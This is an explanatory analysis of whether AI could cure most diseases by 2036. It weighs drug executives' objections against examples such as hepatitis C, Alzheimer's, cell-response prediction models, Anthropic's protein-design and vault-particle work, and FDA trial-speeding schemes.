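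In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei relies less on strong effects alone. He writes that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system, partly because regulators assume that drugs often fail or do harm. He wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose, comparison groups built from existing data, and new surrogate endpoints. Without reforms, he writes, AI will "simply jam or overload this system" with new candidates. His forecast therefore depends on governments as well as on AI. The regulators' assumption is accurate for now, because about nine in ten candidates fail after they enter human trials.

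Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues that raising the odds that a drug works doesn't shorten the time needed to prove it works, according to Transformer. She would prefer more and faster early trials in people, whereas Amodei wants less demanding trials. Both want better surrogate endpoints. AI could help find them, but researchers need data from trials long enough to measure survival before they can show that a blood marker predicts it.

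### Hepatitis C and Alzheimer's disease

Hepatitis C, a viral infection that slowly destroys the liver, is close to an ideal example for Amodei's argument. Scientists identified the virus in 1989, but for ten years they had no good way to test drugs against it in the lab. In 1999 a German group got the virus's genetic material to copy itself in cultured cells, and that single tool let companies screen compounds against the enzymes the virus needs to multiply.

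The FDA approved one of the resulting drugs, sofosbuvir, in 2013, under five years after its first human trial. In 2014 it approved a tablet that combined sofosbuvir with a second drug. In one of the tablet's main trials, which had 865 patients and no placebo group, at least 97% of patients in every treatment group were cured. Doctors could confirm the cure with a blood test 12 weeks after treatment ended.

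Sofosbuvir's strong effect did lead to small, fast trials. The slow part was the 20 years between the discovery of the hepatitis C virus and the drug's first human trial. If AI had cut those 20 years to two, the cure would have taken about seven years, well within Amodei's timeframe. Other infections and many inherited diseases also have a single known cause, and his argument is most convincing for them.

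Alzheimer's disease lacks nearly all of these advantages. Scientists still dispute what causes it, and no single molecule explains it in most patients. The leading theory is that amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, causes the disease. Lecanemab, a drug that removes amyloid, won full FDA approval in 2023 after a trial with 1,795 patients. Over 18 months, patients on the drug still got worse, but 27% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale.

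Prevention, Amodei's goal for Alzheimer's, takes even longer to test. The A4 study tested another anti-amyloid antibody against a placebo in 1,169 older people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. It began in 2014, treated each person for about four and a half years, and reported in 2023 that the drug had made no difference. If the next prevention trial also takes nine years, it has to start by about 2027 for a drug to prevent Alzheimer's by 2036.

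AI could help by finding the real cause, or by giving researchers several good theories to test at once. Each test would still need its own volunteers and years of follow-up. Surrogate endpoints could shorten the wait, but they have already proved unreliable in Alzheimer's. The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, without firm proof that it helped patients, and its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. Prevention would also do little for people who already have the disease, and Amodei accepts in the essay that existing damage may be very hard to reverse.

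Amodei's forecast is more plausible as a count of diseases than as a promise about deaths, although the November video named only common diseases. Most diseases on a list of 7,000 rare ones are more like hepatitis C, with one cause that scientists can find and attack, but the diseases that cause most deaths tend to be more like Alzheimer's. Cancer falls in between, because the word covers more than 200 diseases, some of which doctors can already cure.

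### From a cure to the end of a disease

Hepatitis C also shows that a cure can change little at first. The World Health Organization estimates that in 2022, eight years after the combined tablet came out, about 50 million people still had the infection and roughly 240,000 died of it. Only around one in five of those infected had received the cure by then, and about a million people catch the virus each year.

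The first obstacle to treating hepatitis C was price, as sofosbuvir cost $84,000 per course when it went on sale in the United States. Generic versions have since brought a course down to about $60 in some poorer countries, so price is no longer the main reason people there go untreated. The larger problem is that nearly two-thirds of infected people don't know they have the virus, because it can take decades to cause symptoms. Finding them takes clinics, blood tests and health workers. AI can help organise that work, which is separate from discovering drugs.

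Newer kinds of therapy are harder to distribute than tablets. The CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease requires a specialised laboratory to edit each patient's own cells, and the patient needs chemotherapy and weeks in hospital. Its US list price is $2.2 million. Most babies with the disease are born in sub-Saharan Africa, where Amodei puts average income at about $2,000 a year.

He draws the same distinction, writing that developing a cure is different from eradicating the disease. He is optimistic that AI's medical advances would reach poor countries quickly, because he thinks new medicines generally get used once they exist. But he is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent new technology, and he worries that some people will refuse treatments that work. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and that took until 1980, 184 years after the first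 vaccine.

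## Whether biology is too complex for AI to predict

Four of the five drug executives who objected in November, all except Vertex's Leiden, argued in some form that scientists know too little biology for AI to find cures on Amodei's schedule. They used similar words for different problems. More laboratory work could solve some of these problems within years, but others might limit any AI, however capable.

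### What "complex" can mean

Soriot's remark that disease and biology are complex seems to refer to the number of interacting parts. People have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins, and the effect of changing one can depend on what the others are doing. Those genes make roughly 200 million possible pairs and more than a trillion possible groups of three, so nobody will ever test every combination in a laboratory.

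Ricks's "largely a blank page" and Narasimhan's 5% refer to how little researchers know about biology. The body might be quite predictable if they had measured enough of it.

Plentiful data can also be the wrong kind for predicting a drug's effects. For decades, studies found that people with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, had fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% in a trial of about 15,000 people, but the company stopped the trial in 2006 because 93 people taking the drug had died, against 59 in the comparison group. Millions more health records would have confirmed the link between high HDL and fewer heart attacks, but they couldn't have shown what would happen when a drug raised HDL.

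Yancopoulos's view is closest to this one. 新浪网's *手握1000项专利的“药物狂人”，为何在AI制药时代选择逆行？* (2026), a profile in Chinese, describes him as accepting that algorithms find clues faster but doubting that they can identify which problems are worth solving. Human genetics, experiments and trials are still needed to establish whether a gene takes part in a disease. Ricks made a similar argument in March, saying that chatbots had learned human language but not the language of chemistry, physics and biology, Angelo reports.

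Finally, some of biology may be unpredictable because it depends on chance. When one identical twin develops breast cancer, the other also develops it in fewer than a third of cases, even though they have almost the same DNA and usually grew up together. Part of the difference comes from their lives as adults, but part is probably luck, such as which cell happens to mutate. More data could never remove this uncertainty. It is a smaller obstacle for medicine than it sounds, though, because a drug can work without anyone knowing who would have fallen ill. Doctors can cure nearly all patients with hepatitis C, for example, without being able to predict exactly how the disease would progress in each one.

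The five executives' objections all concern things that scientists could in principle find out. None of them argued that chance makes biology unpredictable. This fits Narasimhan's statement that he and the AI companies disagree only about how long it will take.

### What 5% could measure

Stenlund quotes Narasimhan hedging the 5% with a phrase like "we would argue". The share changes enormously with what one counts.

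| What one could count | Rough share |
|---|---|
| Human proteins with at least a roughly known function | 90% |
| Human proteins that an approved drug acts on | 3–4% |
| Drug candidates that succeed after entering human trials, by Novartis's figure | 8% |

The first row overstates what scientists know. It counts a protein as known if researchers have, for example, seen it cut other proteins, even if they don't know what happens to a patient who has too much of it. The second row measures what companies have used, which is less than what scientists understand.

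The success rate is probably the most useful of the three because it measures how often predictions are right. A company that starts a human trial is predicting that its theory of the disease and its molecule are good enough, and about 92 times in 100 the drug fails. Some of those failures have commercial causes, so the rate doesn't only measure gaps in scientific knowledge. But it makes Narasimhan's position more precise. According to Stenlund, Novartis hopes that AI will help raise the rate from 8% to 12% within a decade. That would mean 50% more successes from the same number of candidates, but 88 in every 100 would still fail.

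His comparison with programming and language has a weakness. Language models learned to write from trillions of words of text, without relying on linguistics, which had no complete theory of grammar. Biology lacks data at that scale, but scientists may not have to understand it before AI can predict it.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the executives' remarks make an argument that none of them spelled out in full:

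1. AI predicts well only where it has plenty of good data.
2. Data on the causes of human disease are scarce or of the wrong kind.
3. So AI can't yet reliably choose the right targets, and drugs aimed at the wrong targets will fail however good the molecules are.

Protein structure is the best evidence for the first step. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could in theory fold in about 10^300 ways. Having so many possibilities made a protein's structure hard to predict, but AlphaFold largely solved the problem.

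AI had two advantages in predicting protein structures. Since 1971 scientists have deposited the structures they work out in a free public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 when Google DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold. Recreating that archive would cost around $17 billion, at a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure. Predictions could also be checked against experiments. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP had tried to predict structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded anything above about 90 as comparable to an experiment.

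A large number of interacting parts doesn't by itself make a problem too hard for AI, which weakens the simplest version of Soriot's objection. But few other questions in drug discovery have an archive and a contest, as protein structure prediction does. Ricks told an interviewer in March that predicting protein structure was "maybe 1,000th of the kind of problems" his scientists face, according to Angelo. The fraction is a figure of speech, but he concluded that the industry should build many narrow models, each trained on data for one type of problem.

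The word "only" in the first step is too strong. AI has also done very well in mathematics, where unsolved problems have no archive of answers to learn from. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) observes that most AI discoveries have come in areas where people can check the result fairly quickly, citing decades-old mathematical puzzles that AI agents were solving at a rate of several a month. Fast checking can partly replace data, because an AI that can check its own attempts can make many and keep the one that works. But AI has no archive of answers for theories of Alzheimer's disease either, and the final check of such a theory is a trial that lasts years.

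### Predicting what a cell will do

The second step is harder to test for whole patients than for single cells. If AI could predict what happens inside a cell when a drug blocks a particular protein, researchers could try thousands of targets on a computer and test only the most promising in the laboratory. Several teams have built large models to do this. One of them, scGPT, learned from the gene activity of 33 million human cells by predicting hidden readings, much as a language model learns by predicting missing words.

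Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested such models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, published in *Nature Methods*. They used data from an experiment in which other scientists had switched on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. They gave seven deep-learning models the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used the models to predict how the other 62 pairs would change the activity of the cells' remaining genes. They repeated the test five times with different pairs held back.

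One study compared seven deep-learning models with a simple method that predicts the effect of switching on two genes by adding their separate effects. If switching on gene A raises the activity of a third gene by two units, and switching on gene B raises it by one, the method predicts that switching on both will raise it by three. All seven models made larger errors than the simple method.

Adding the separate effects of altering two genes can't predict the cases where the two together do something unexpected, and those cases are what people usually mean when they call biology complex. None of the deep-learning models was better at finding these interactions than a rule that always predicts no change. In a second test, the models predicted the effects of altering single genes that had not been altered in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average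 effect of altering the other genes.

One result in the paper suggests why. The researchers' own linear model made clearly better predictions when given data from experiments in which scientists had altered genes, but hardly improved when given data from undisturbed cells. Millions of measurements of undisturbed cells seem to be a little like the HDL studies, in that they record which things occur together but not what happens when someone intervenes. The shortage is therefore mostly of data from interventions, and collecting more data from undisturbed cells would do little to fix it.

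That comparison is more than a year old and has had serious replies. In October 2025 Miller, Greenig and colleagues argued in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the usual scores are misleading. Most genes barely react to any given change, so a guess of "about average" scores well while missing everything of interest. When they gave more weight to the genes that did react, deep-learning models beat such guesses. This is a fair criticism of the scoring, but beating an uninformative guess is still a weak test for a tool that is supposed to choose targets.

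The newer models also have better data. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a model called State, trained partly on data from more than 100 million cells that scientists had altered with drugs or genetic tools. Arc reported that State beat the simple methods. Its main task was to predict how a change would affect one type of cell when its effect on some other types was already known, which is easier than predicting what an untested gene will do. In early 2026 a team at GenBio AI, a company that builds biological models, compared more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. Some still failed to beat simple methods, but others clearly beat them at predicting the effects of both genetic changes and drugs. With enough data, the best models came close to the limit that experimental noise sets on accuracy.

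As of late 2026, AI can therefore predict some of the ways cells respond, and it does better where researchers have run many relevant experiments. That supports the first step of the executives' argument and makes the second look temporary, at least for cells in a dish. Predicting how patients respond is much harder. Most of these experiments use cancer cell lines, which grow easily in laboratories, and measure them within days. Alzheimer's develops over decades in a brain made of many types of cell, so a company would learn very little about it from an accurate model of a leukaemia cell.

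### Choosing targets with human genetics

Everyone is born with some genes that work differently from other people's, and these differences provide a large source of data on the effects of lifelong biological changes without requiring a trial. A person with a broken copy of a gene is a natural test of a drug that would block the gene's protein. Because parents pass on one version of a gene or the other by chance, differences between carriers and everyone else are more likely to show cause and effect than ordinary correlations are.

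Part of the harm from torcetrapib, Pfizer's HDL-raising drug, probably came from a side effect on blood pressure, so raising HDL might still have been a good idea. In 2012 geneticists found that people with a gene variant that raises HDL from birth had no fewer heart attacks than other people. If Pfizer had known this in the 1990s, it might have chosen another target.

Genetic evidence did correctly identify another cholesterol gene, PCSK9, as a drug target. In 2006 researchers reported that about 2.6% of the Black participants in a long American study had a broken copy. Their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, was 28% lower than other participants', and their risk of coronary heart disease was 88% lower. Regeneron and its partner Sanofi developed an antibody against the protein, which the FDA approved in 2015. In a trial of 18,924 patients who had recently had a heart attack or similar emergency,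 it cut the risk of further serious heart problems by 15% over about three years. The benefit was much smaller than the genetic evidence had suggested, presumably because carriers have had low cholesterol since birth, while patients start treatment after decades of damage.

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) looked at 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease that companies had worked on. Human genetics linked the target to the disease in only 7.3% of the pairs, and those pairs were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from Phase 1 to approval.

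If about one in ten candidates succeeds overall, that ratio implies that roughly 23% succeed with genetic support and 9% without it, so most fail either way. The gain is larger than the one Novartis hopes to get from AI. But the study compared programmes after the fact, and genetically supported targets could have other advantages, such as being involved in better-understood diseases.

Regeneron has built much of its strategy around this evidence. Its genetics centre has spent 14 years developing its capacity to check targets, according to *A genomics library for the AI era* (Ellison, 2026). Sina (新浪网) reports that the centre has data on the protein-coding genes of more than three million people, along with anonymised health information. Machine learning helps it process the sequences, connect them to health records and look for links between variants and diseases. So Yancopoulos is sceptical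 even though his company uses AI on the right kind of data, and he thinks the data matter more than the algorithm.

His company's obesity research shows both the strengths and the limits of genetics. Regeneron compared about 645,000 people and found that those with a broken copy of a gene called GPR75 were 54% less likely to be obese. Only about 4 people in 10,000 have a broken copy, so a study of 10,000 people would have found almost nothing. Experiments in mice supported the link, and Regeneron began exploring three types of drug. It published the finding in 2021, and according to 新浪网, the work is still at an early stage five years later.

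Without evidence like this, companies tend to choose targets that have already worked for someone else. According to a 2023 analysis in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, cited by Sina (新浪网), the share of the ten largest drugmakers' projects on targets that at least five companies were pursuing rose from about 16% in 2000 to 68% in 2020. Commercial caution explains some of this increase, but one would also expect it if drugmakers found new targets hard to predict.

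The third step of the executives' argument is therefore roughly right for now. AI can't reliably pick winning targets from existing data for most common diseases. But Minikel and colleagues estimated that companies had tested only 1% or 2% of the gene–disease links that genetics supports. Not all of those links would lead to good drugs, since a gene may be impossible to reach with a drug or may do something essential elsewhere in the body. AI already has decent data for sorting through them, so this work can start before researchers understand the rest of the biology.

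### Drugs that came before explanations

The executives also assume that a company needs to understand a disease to treat it, but some treatments worked before anyone could explain them. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, and scientists still debate exactly how they work. People took aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried lithium on patients with mania in 1949 because it had calmed his guinea pigs. It remains one of the best treatments for bipolar disorder, though scientists still don't agree on how it works. The FDA doesn't require a company to prove how a drug works before approving it.

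A company can develop an effective drug without understanding the whole body if it understands the right small part. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes swap pieces and create an abnormal protein that makes white blood cells multiply. The drug imatinib, approved in 2001, blocks that protein. It turned a disease that killed most patients within several years into one that most live with for decades. The drug would have worked just as well if scientists in 2001 had been ignorant of 95% or even 99% of human biology.

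These examples rule out the claim that AI can't cure anything until someone has mapped the body, but they give little reason to expect cures for most diseases by 2036. Cade was lucky, and researchers can't plan on that kind of luck. Imatinib worked so well because a single fault drives the disease it treats, and researchers haven't found such a fault in Alzheimer's or depression. AI might reduce the reliance on luck, for example by testing thousands of compounds on diseased cells and picking out those that make the cells look healthy, whatever the reason. But this requires cells that reproduce the disease faithfully, which nobody has for most mental illnesses.

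### Making the missing data

AI companies' more ambitious answer to the shortage of data is that AI can help produce it. Anthropic's protein-design experiment, published in August 2026, is a good example because outside laboratories measured the results. The company asked two Claude models to design small proteins that would attach to 15 target proteins, a common early task in drug design. After the first prompt, nobody gave the models any scientific guidance. They chose where on each target to attach, ran specialised design programs, and picked the designs to make. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience then made and tested 1,320 of the designs.

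The laboratories found that 354 designs attached to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of designs succeeded, depending on the model and set-up, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic gives as typical. The two largest public collections of such designs together hold about 770 successes from 5,700 attempts, so this one campaign produced almost half as many successes as both combined. It also recorded nearly a thousand failures, which are just as useful for training the next model. None of Claude's 90 designs for the remaining target, a large and smooth bacterial protein, worked.

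The experiment weakens Ricks's complaint that chatbots learned the wrong language. Claude is a general language model, but it did the work by running the kind of specialised models that he recommends, so the two approaches no longer look like alternatives.

The data it produced, though, cover only chemistry, showing which proteins stick to which. They don't show whether blocking any of the targets would help a sick person. Doctors have known for decades that blocking one of them, the inflammation protein TNFα, does help, because drugs such as Humira work that way. Anthropic itself describes attaching to a target as only the first step towards a drug, and notes that small proteins of this type aren't a standard kind of medicine. AI can fill in this part of Ricks's map quickly because each test takes weeks and needs no patients, but other parts will fill in more slowly.

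### The vault particles

The research that Anthropic published in early November, just as the drug executives' criticism appeared, shows both the quick and the slow parts in one project. It concerned the vault, a large hollow particle whose function is still unknown, although a typical human cell is thought to contain about 10,000 of them. *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, the preprint by Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues behind the announcement, lists proposed roles in drug resistance, transport within the cell, signalling and immunity, but none has been confirmed. The vault is therefore a strong example of the ignorance the executives described.

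Human vaults are complicated, so the team looked for simpler relatives in bacteria and in the viruses that infect them. Studying the bacterial versions of some other human proteins had already led scientists directly to what the human ones do.

Claude searched about 15 billion protein sequences and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 major groups of bacteria and four of archaea, another kind of single-celled organism. The team chose 44 to try to make in the laboratory. Antipov (2026) reports in *Claude вскрыл молекулярную загадку возрастом 40 лет. Но внутри обнаружилась новая тайна* that 15 of these dissolved properly, seven formed particles that looked like vaults, and further checks confirmed the shape of four. In the preprint's summary, the team reports isolating vaults from eight proteins, so the two accounts must use different criteria.

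The researchers then worked out the three-dimensional structure of one of them, from a virus, by freezing the particles and combining electron microscope images of them. Its shell consists of 96 copies of one protein, compared with 78 in a human vault, and holds about 25% more. The team could make the shell even bigger by lengthening the protein.

Besides speeding up the purification, Claude ran the image-processing software under the researchers' direction and had a first complete structure after 34 hours. The final version took about a week, while Anthropic estimates that this work usually takes several. The whole project took less than four months, according to 凤凰网's *Claude协助Anthropic首次解析原核Vault结构，3天纯化流程缩至90分钟* (2026).

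Claude also made mistakes, which human researchers noticed and corrected. It designed a faulty procedure for growing cells, which delayed the team by two weeks, and it skipped standard steps in the early image processing, which produced flawed structures. Anthropic accurately presents the work as a collaboration between scientists and a capable assistant. Claude's role in discovering the enzyme system that the company had announced in September was more disputed. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its own research with Claude and that the supposed discovery matched it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

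Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) calls the result "the first 3D structure of a vault particle found in prokaryotic cells". The team made its particles by putting the genes into *E. coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium. It hasn't yet shown that they form in the organisms the genes came from, though a reader could easily take the quoted description to mean that bacteria naturally contain such vaults.

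Still, the result adds to the data that biology lacks, because no one had previously shown that these bacterial and viral proteins could build a vault. As with protein structure, the fastest steps had either an enormous database to search or an image to check the answer against, but no database lists what vaults do.

The team found a clue in the unidentified molecule that sits in a small pocket of each of the 96 proteins. Claude noticed that the molecule's shape resembles that of coenzyme A, which cells use to move chemical groups around. If the match is confirmed, researchers will have a specific idea to test, though this would be an early step, like the GPR75 finding.

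Vaults could also become useful before anyone explains them. Scientists at the Broad Institute already use them to record the gene activity of cells, according to Research & Development World. Anthropic suggests that enlarged vaults might one day carry enzymes to where a patient needs them, though nobody has shown yet that they can.

The project didn't identify a target, test a treatment or study a patient, and it might never lead to any of those. Mice that lack individual parts of the vault survive, so scientists could work out what vaults do and still find that no major disease depends on them.

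## How much time AI can take out of drug development

Of the drug executives' objections, the one about the time needed to test drugs in people depends least on how capable AI becomes. Even if AI gave a company the right target and a nearly perfect molecule tomorrow, the company would still have to give the drug to people and wait for their disease to respond, and some diseases respond slowly.

Osteoporosis, which weakens older people's bones, is a good test of the objection because researchers can already predict unusually well which drugs will work. Rats lose bone after surgeons remove their ovaries, much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rats tend to help women. Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, against 57.8% for all diseases. These trials still typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people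 for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Even people with weak bones break them fairly rarely, so a company has to wait for enough fractures to compare its drug with existing treatment. Only two drug candidates for the disease remain in late-stage trials, though the cost of trials may not be the only reason, since cheap generic drugs probably put companies off too.

Teslo was replying to Amodei, who had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. In osteoporosis, good predictions made success more likely but did not make the trials short, which supports her view.

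### Three kinds of delay

Narasimhan of Novartis described the problem more generally on 30 June 2026 at *The Briefing*, an event where Anthropic launched a research tool called Claude Science. According to MedCity News (2026), he divided the time it takes to develop a drug into information, operational and biological latency, or delay.

Information latency is the time scientists spend finding the information they need. Narasimhan thought AI could cut it almost to zero. Operational latency is the time spent organising trials and experiments and getting work done in a large company. He thought AI could reduce this significantly. Biological latency is the time an experiment takes to run in cells, animals or people. "I think the biological latency we're stuck with", he said, and he put it at about 60% of the total.

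A Huntington's disease project would involve all three. A team might spend weeks reading old trials to learn why earlier drugs failed, and AI can do that in hours. The team might then spend months writing the trial protocol and signing contracts with hospitals. AI can help with some of this. Novartis' *Smarter decisions at scale* describes tools that summarise what worked in past studies so that teams can draft and test protocols faster. After that, the team has to find out whether treated patients decline more slowly than untreated ones. Huntington's usually progresses over 10 to 20 years, so a few months of data would show very little.

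AI can speed up only part of the operational work of recruiting patients. Software can search medical records for eligible patients far faster than hospital staff can. But if only a few thousand people in a country have a disease, AI can't increase that number, and patients still have to agree to take part.

### Narasimhan's two forecasts

Narasimhan gave the *Financial Times* more cautious figures in November than he had given at the June event. The June figures in the table come from MedCity News and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, and the November figures come from 自由時報 and Stenlund.

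| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average development time | From 12 years to 7 or 8 | From 12 years to 8 |
| Success rate | From 8% to 16% | From 8% to 12% |
| Deadline | None | Within ten years |
| Source of the saving | Information and operational delay, about 40% of the total | Up to two of the four years before human trials, with the rest unspecified |

The forecasts for development time are close. Narasimhan attributes 40 per cent of the 12 years to information and operational delays, so a company that removed all of them would save 4.8 years and still need 7.2. His June forecast of "seven or eight" years was therefore near the minimum. The November figure of eight years would still require companies to remove more than four-fifths of those delays.

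His forecasts for the success rate differ much more. In June he spoke of doubling it, whereas in November he hoped to raise it by half. The two may be compatible, because the June forecast described what the tools could eventually do and the November one was a target for the next ten years. Anyone who quotes the 16% should also mention that he used a lower figure five months later.

The saving in discovery is the best supported part of the forecast. In January, Narasimhan was already aiming to halve those four years, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan joins Anthropic's board*. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that senior scientists at several large drugmakers said in November that AI had cut the time needed to create new molecules and move them into trials by as much as half. Accounts of the *Financial Times* interview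 differ on whether Novartis has already achieved this. קאהאן writes that the technology already saves up to two years, while Stenlund writes only that the company thinks it can.

If two of the four years saved come from discovery, the other two have to come from the eight years of human trials and FDA review. Cutting those eight years by a quarter is the less certain half of the forecast.

### Could one project finish in time?

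If AI eliminated the discovery stage, about eight of the 12 years would remain. A project begun in December 2026 would go straight into human trials and finish around the end of 2034, almost two years before Amodei's deadline of November 2036. With the two-year discovery stage that Novartis hopes for, it would finish in December 2036, a month late.

So the length of trials doesn't by itself rule out a new cure within the decade, but it leaves no time to try again after a failure. Based on the US health department's average phase lengths, Phase 2 ends a little over four years after the first human trial begins, so a company that started trials in December 2026 with the wrong target would find out early in 2031. Even if AI produced a replacement the same day, the new drug wouldn't reach patients until 2039.

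Drugmakers can get around this by testing many candidates at once. If each has an 8% chance of success, independent of the others, testing 28 gives a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. At a 12% success rate, it takes about 18. The industry can afford that many trials for a common cancer, but not for each of thousands of rare diseases.

The second condition often doesn't hold either. If 28 Alzheimer's drugs all removed amyloid and amyloid were the wrong target, all 28 would fail. AI could propose more varied targets, but Narasimhan said in June that AI has largely not solved the problem of choosing the right one.

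### What a higher success rate would do

The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). If 8% of the candidates that enter trials are approved, it would take about 575 candidates a year to produce that many drugs. If 12% were approved, the same 575 candidates would produce 69 drugs a year.

Nobody has an exact count of diseases without a treatment. By a common estimate, about 95% of the roughly 7,000 known rare diseases, or around 6,650, have no approved drug. The last column shows how long it would take to approve a drug for each of them if every new drug treated a different disease.

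| Success rate | Approvals a year from 575 candidates | Years to cover 6,650 diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 46 | 145 |
| 12% | 69 | 96 |
| 16% | 92 | 72 |

The latest figures are somewhat better. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists 46 drugs approved by 9 October, a pace of about 60 for the full year. From that base, the three success rates would give roughly 60, 90 and 120 approvals a year. Even 120 a year would take more than half a century.

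In practice, many new drugs aren't the first treatment for a disease. The 2026 list includes three products that help doctors read scans, a general anaesthetic and two insulins for type 2 diabetes. Two other drugs treat the same very rare disease, in which muscle and other soft tissue turns to bone. In 2025, 25 of the 46 approvals were for rare diseases. If only those counted, and each treated a different untreated disease, the job would still take about 177 years with a rise to 12%.

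These calculations are too pessimistic in some ways. The FDA keeps most gene therapies off this list, including one for inherited deafness that it approved in April 2026. One drug can also treat several diseases. And the number of candidates may grow, because faster discovery should produce more of them. With twice as many candidates and a 12% success rate, approvals would reach 138 a year, but companies would need enough money, hospitals and patients for twice as many trials.

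A higher success rate also takes years to increase approvals, because a candidate that enters trials in 2036 will reach patients in the 2040s. Most approved drugs treat a disease without curing it, so these are generous estimates of progress towards Amodei's goal.

Narasimhan argued the opposite in June, that small percentages matter in an industry this large. According to The Decoder, he said that the big companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years. Another 23 drugs a year would be a large gain by that standard and would help many patients, but most diseases would remain uncured.

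On Citeline's recent figures, AI would have to lift the Phase 2 pass rate from 28% to 42% to raise the overall success rate by half through that phase alone. To double the overall rate through Phase 1 alone, it would have to lift that phase's pass rate from 47% to 94%. The Decoder reports that Narasimhan expects better safety predictions and better molecules to help, which should mostly improve Phase 1. Doubling the overall rate would almost certainly take better drug targets as well.

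Teslo adds that AI can't learn to predict the results of human trials from cells and mice alone. It needs data from people, which come from trials, so trials also limit how fast its predictions improve. She therefore wants more early trials, which are small and finish fairly quickly.

### Cutting paperwork and idle time

The FDA has started several schemes to speed up development, most of which deal with paperwork. In April 2026 it announced two trials that report results to the agency as they come in. AstraZeneca is testing a drug for a type of lymphoma in one, and Amgen is testing a lung cancer drug in the other. Normally, hospitals send their data to the company, which analyses them and submits them to the FDA after the trial phase ends. A pause usually follows before the next phase starts. The FDA hopes that seeing the data in real time will remove most of this pause and eventually allow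 the phases to run as one continuous trial.

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said that 45% of the time between a Phase 1 trial and the application for approval is "dead time", which companies spend on paperwork and other administration, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). If about seven of Narasimhan's eight years come before the application, eliminating that dead time would save roughly three years. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, gave a lower estimate, saying AI could save as much as 20%, 30% or 40% of trial time. Either saving could be enough to cut the two years from human trials that Narasimhan's November forecast requires.

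But both officials were promoting a new scheme, and two trials can't show how much time it will save across the industry. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics have asked the agency to set specific goals and measures for the larger pilot due to follow.

The FDA has also shortened its review for selected drugs. Under a voucher scheme announced in June 2025, it aims to decide in one to two months. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* gives the standard time as 10 to 12 months, so the scheme would save about nine. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists 11 approvals up to 19 October 2026, including a drug for advanced pancreatic cancer.

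The scheme speeds up review by giving reviewers parts of the application early and having them discuss the drug with senior officials in a joint meeting, not by replacing them with AI. The agency says its standards of evidence haven't changed. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports complaints that nobody outside the agency knows how it picks the drugs, and that the agency left several questions from Congress unanswered. It would also be hard to review every application this quickly, because senior officials can attend only a limited number of meetings.

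A third scheme covers the period before the first human trial. Companies will work with approved research institutions to prepare their applications, and the FDA will review each part as soon as it is ready. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) forecasts the first submissions for 2027. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that officials estimate the scheme will save 6 to 12 months. The FDA gives the same range for the time companies would save just by no longer sending manufacturing data it doesn't need at that stage. The two savings may overlap, so adding them together could overstate the total.

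Australia already has a simpler system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo informally that patients there get their first dose about twice as fast as in the United States.

By the optimistic estimates, AI and the FDA might save two years in discovery, three years of dead time and nine months of review. That would leave a little over six of the 12 years, a year less than Narasimhan attributes to biology, so at least one of the estimates is probably too generous.

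### Needing fewer patients

Amodei's main reply to the time objection is that better drugs will need smaller trials. For diseases where researchers count events such as fractures or heart attacks, this argument is stronger than Teslo allows. A trial's ability to detect a drug's benefit in these diseases depends on the number of events. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 630 events for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that cuts the risk by a fifth, but only about 65 if the drug halves the risk.

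If 2% of untreated patients have an event each year, a trial of the weaker drug would have to follow about 11,700 people for three years. A trial of the stronger one could follow 1,450 people for three years or 4,350 people for one year. When the effect is large, a three-year trial therefore needs fewer people, and the company can enroll more than that to get a faster answer. Researchers can also check the results partway through and stop early if the benefit is overwhelming.

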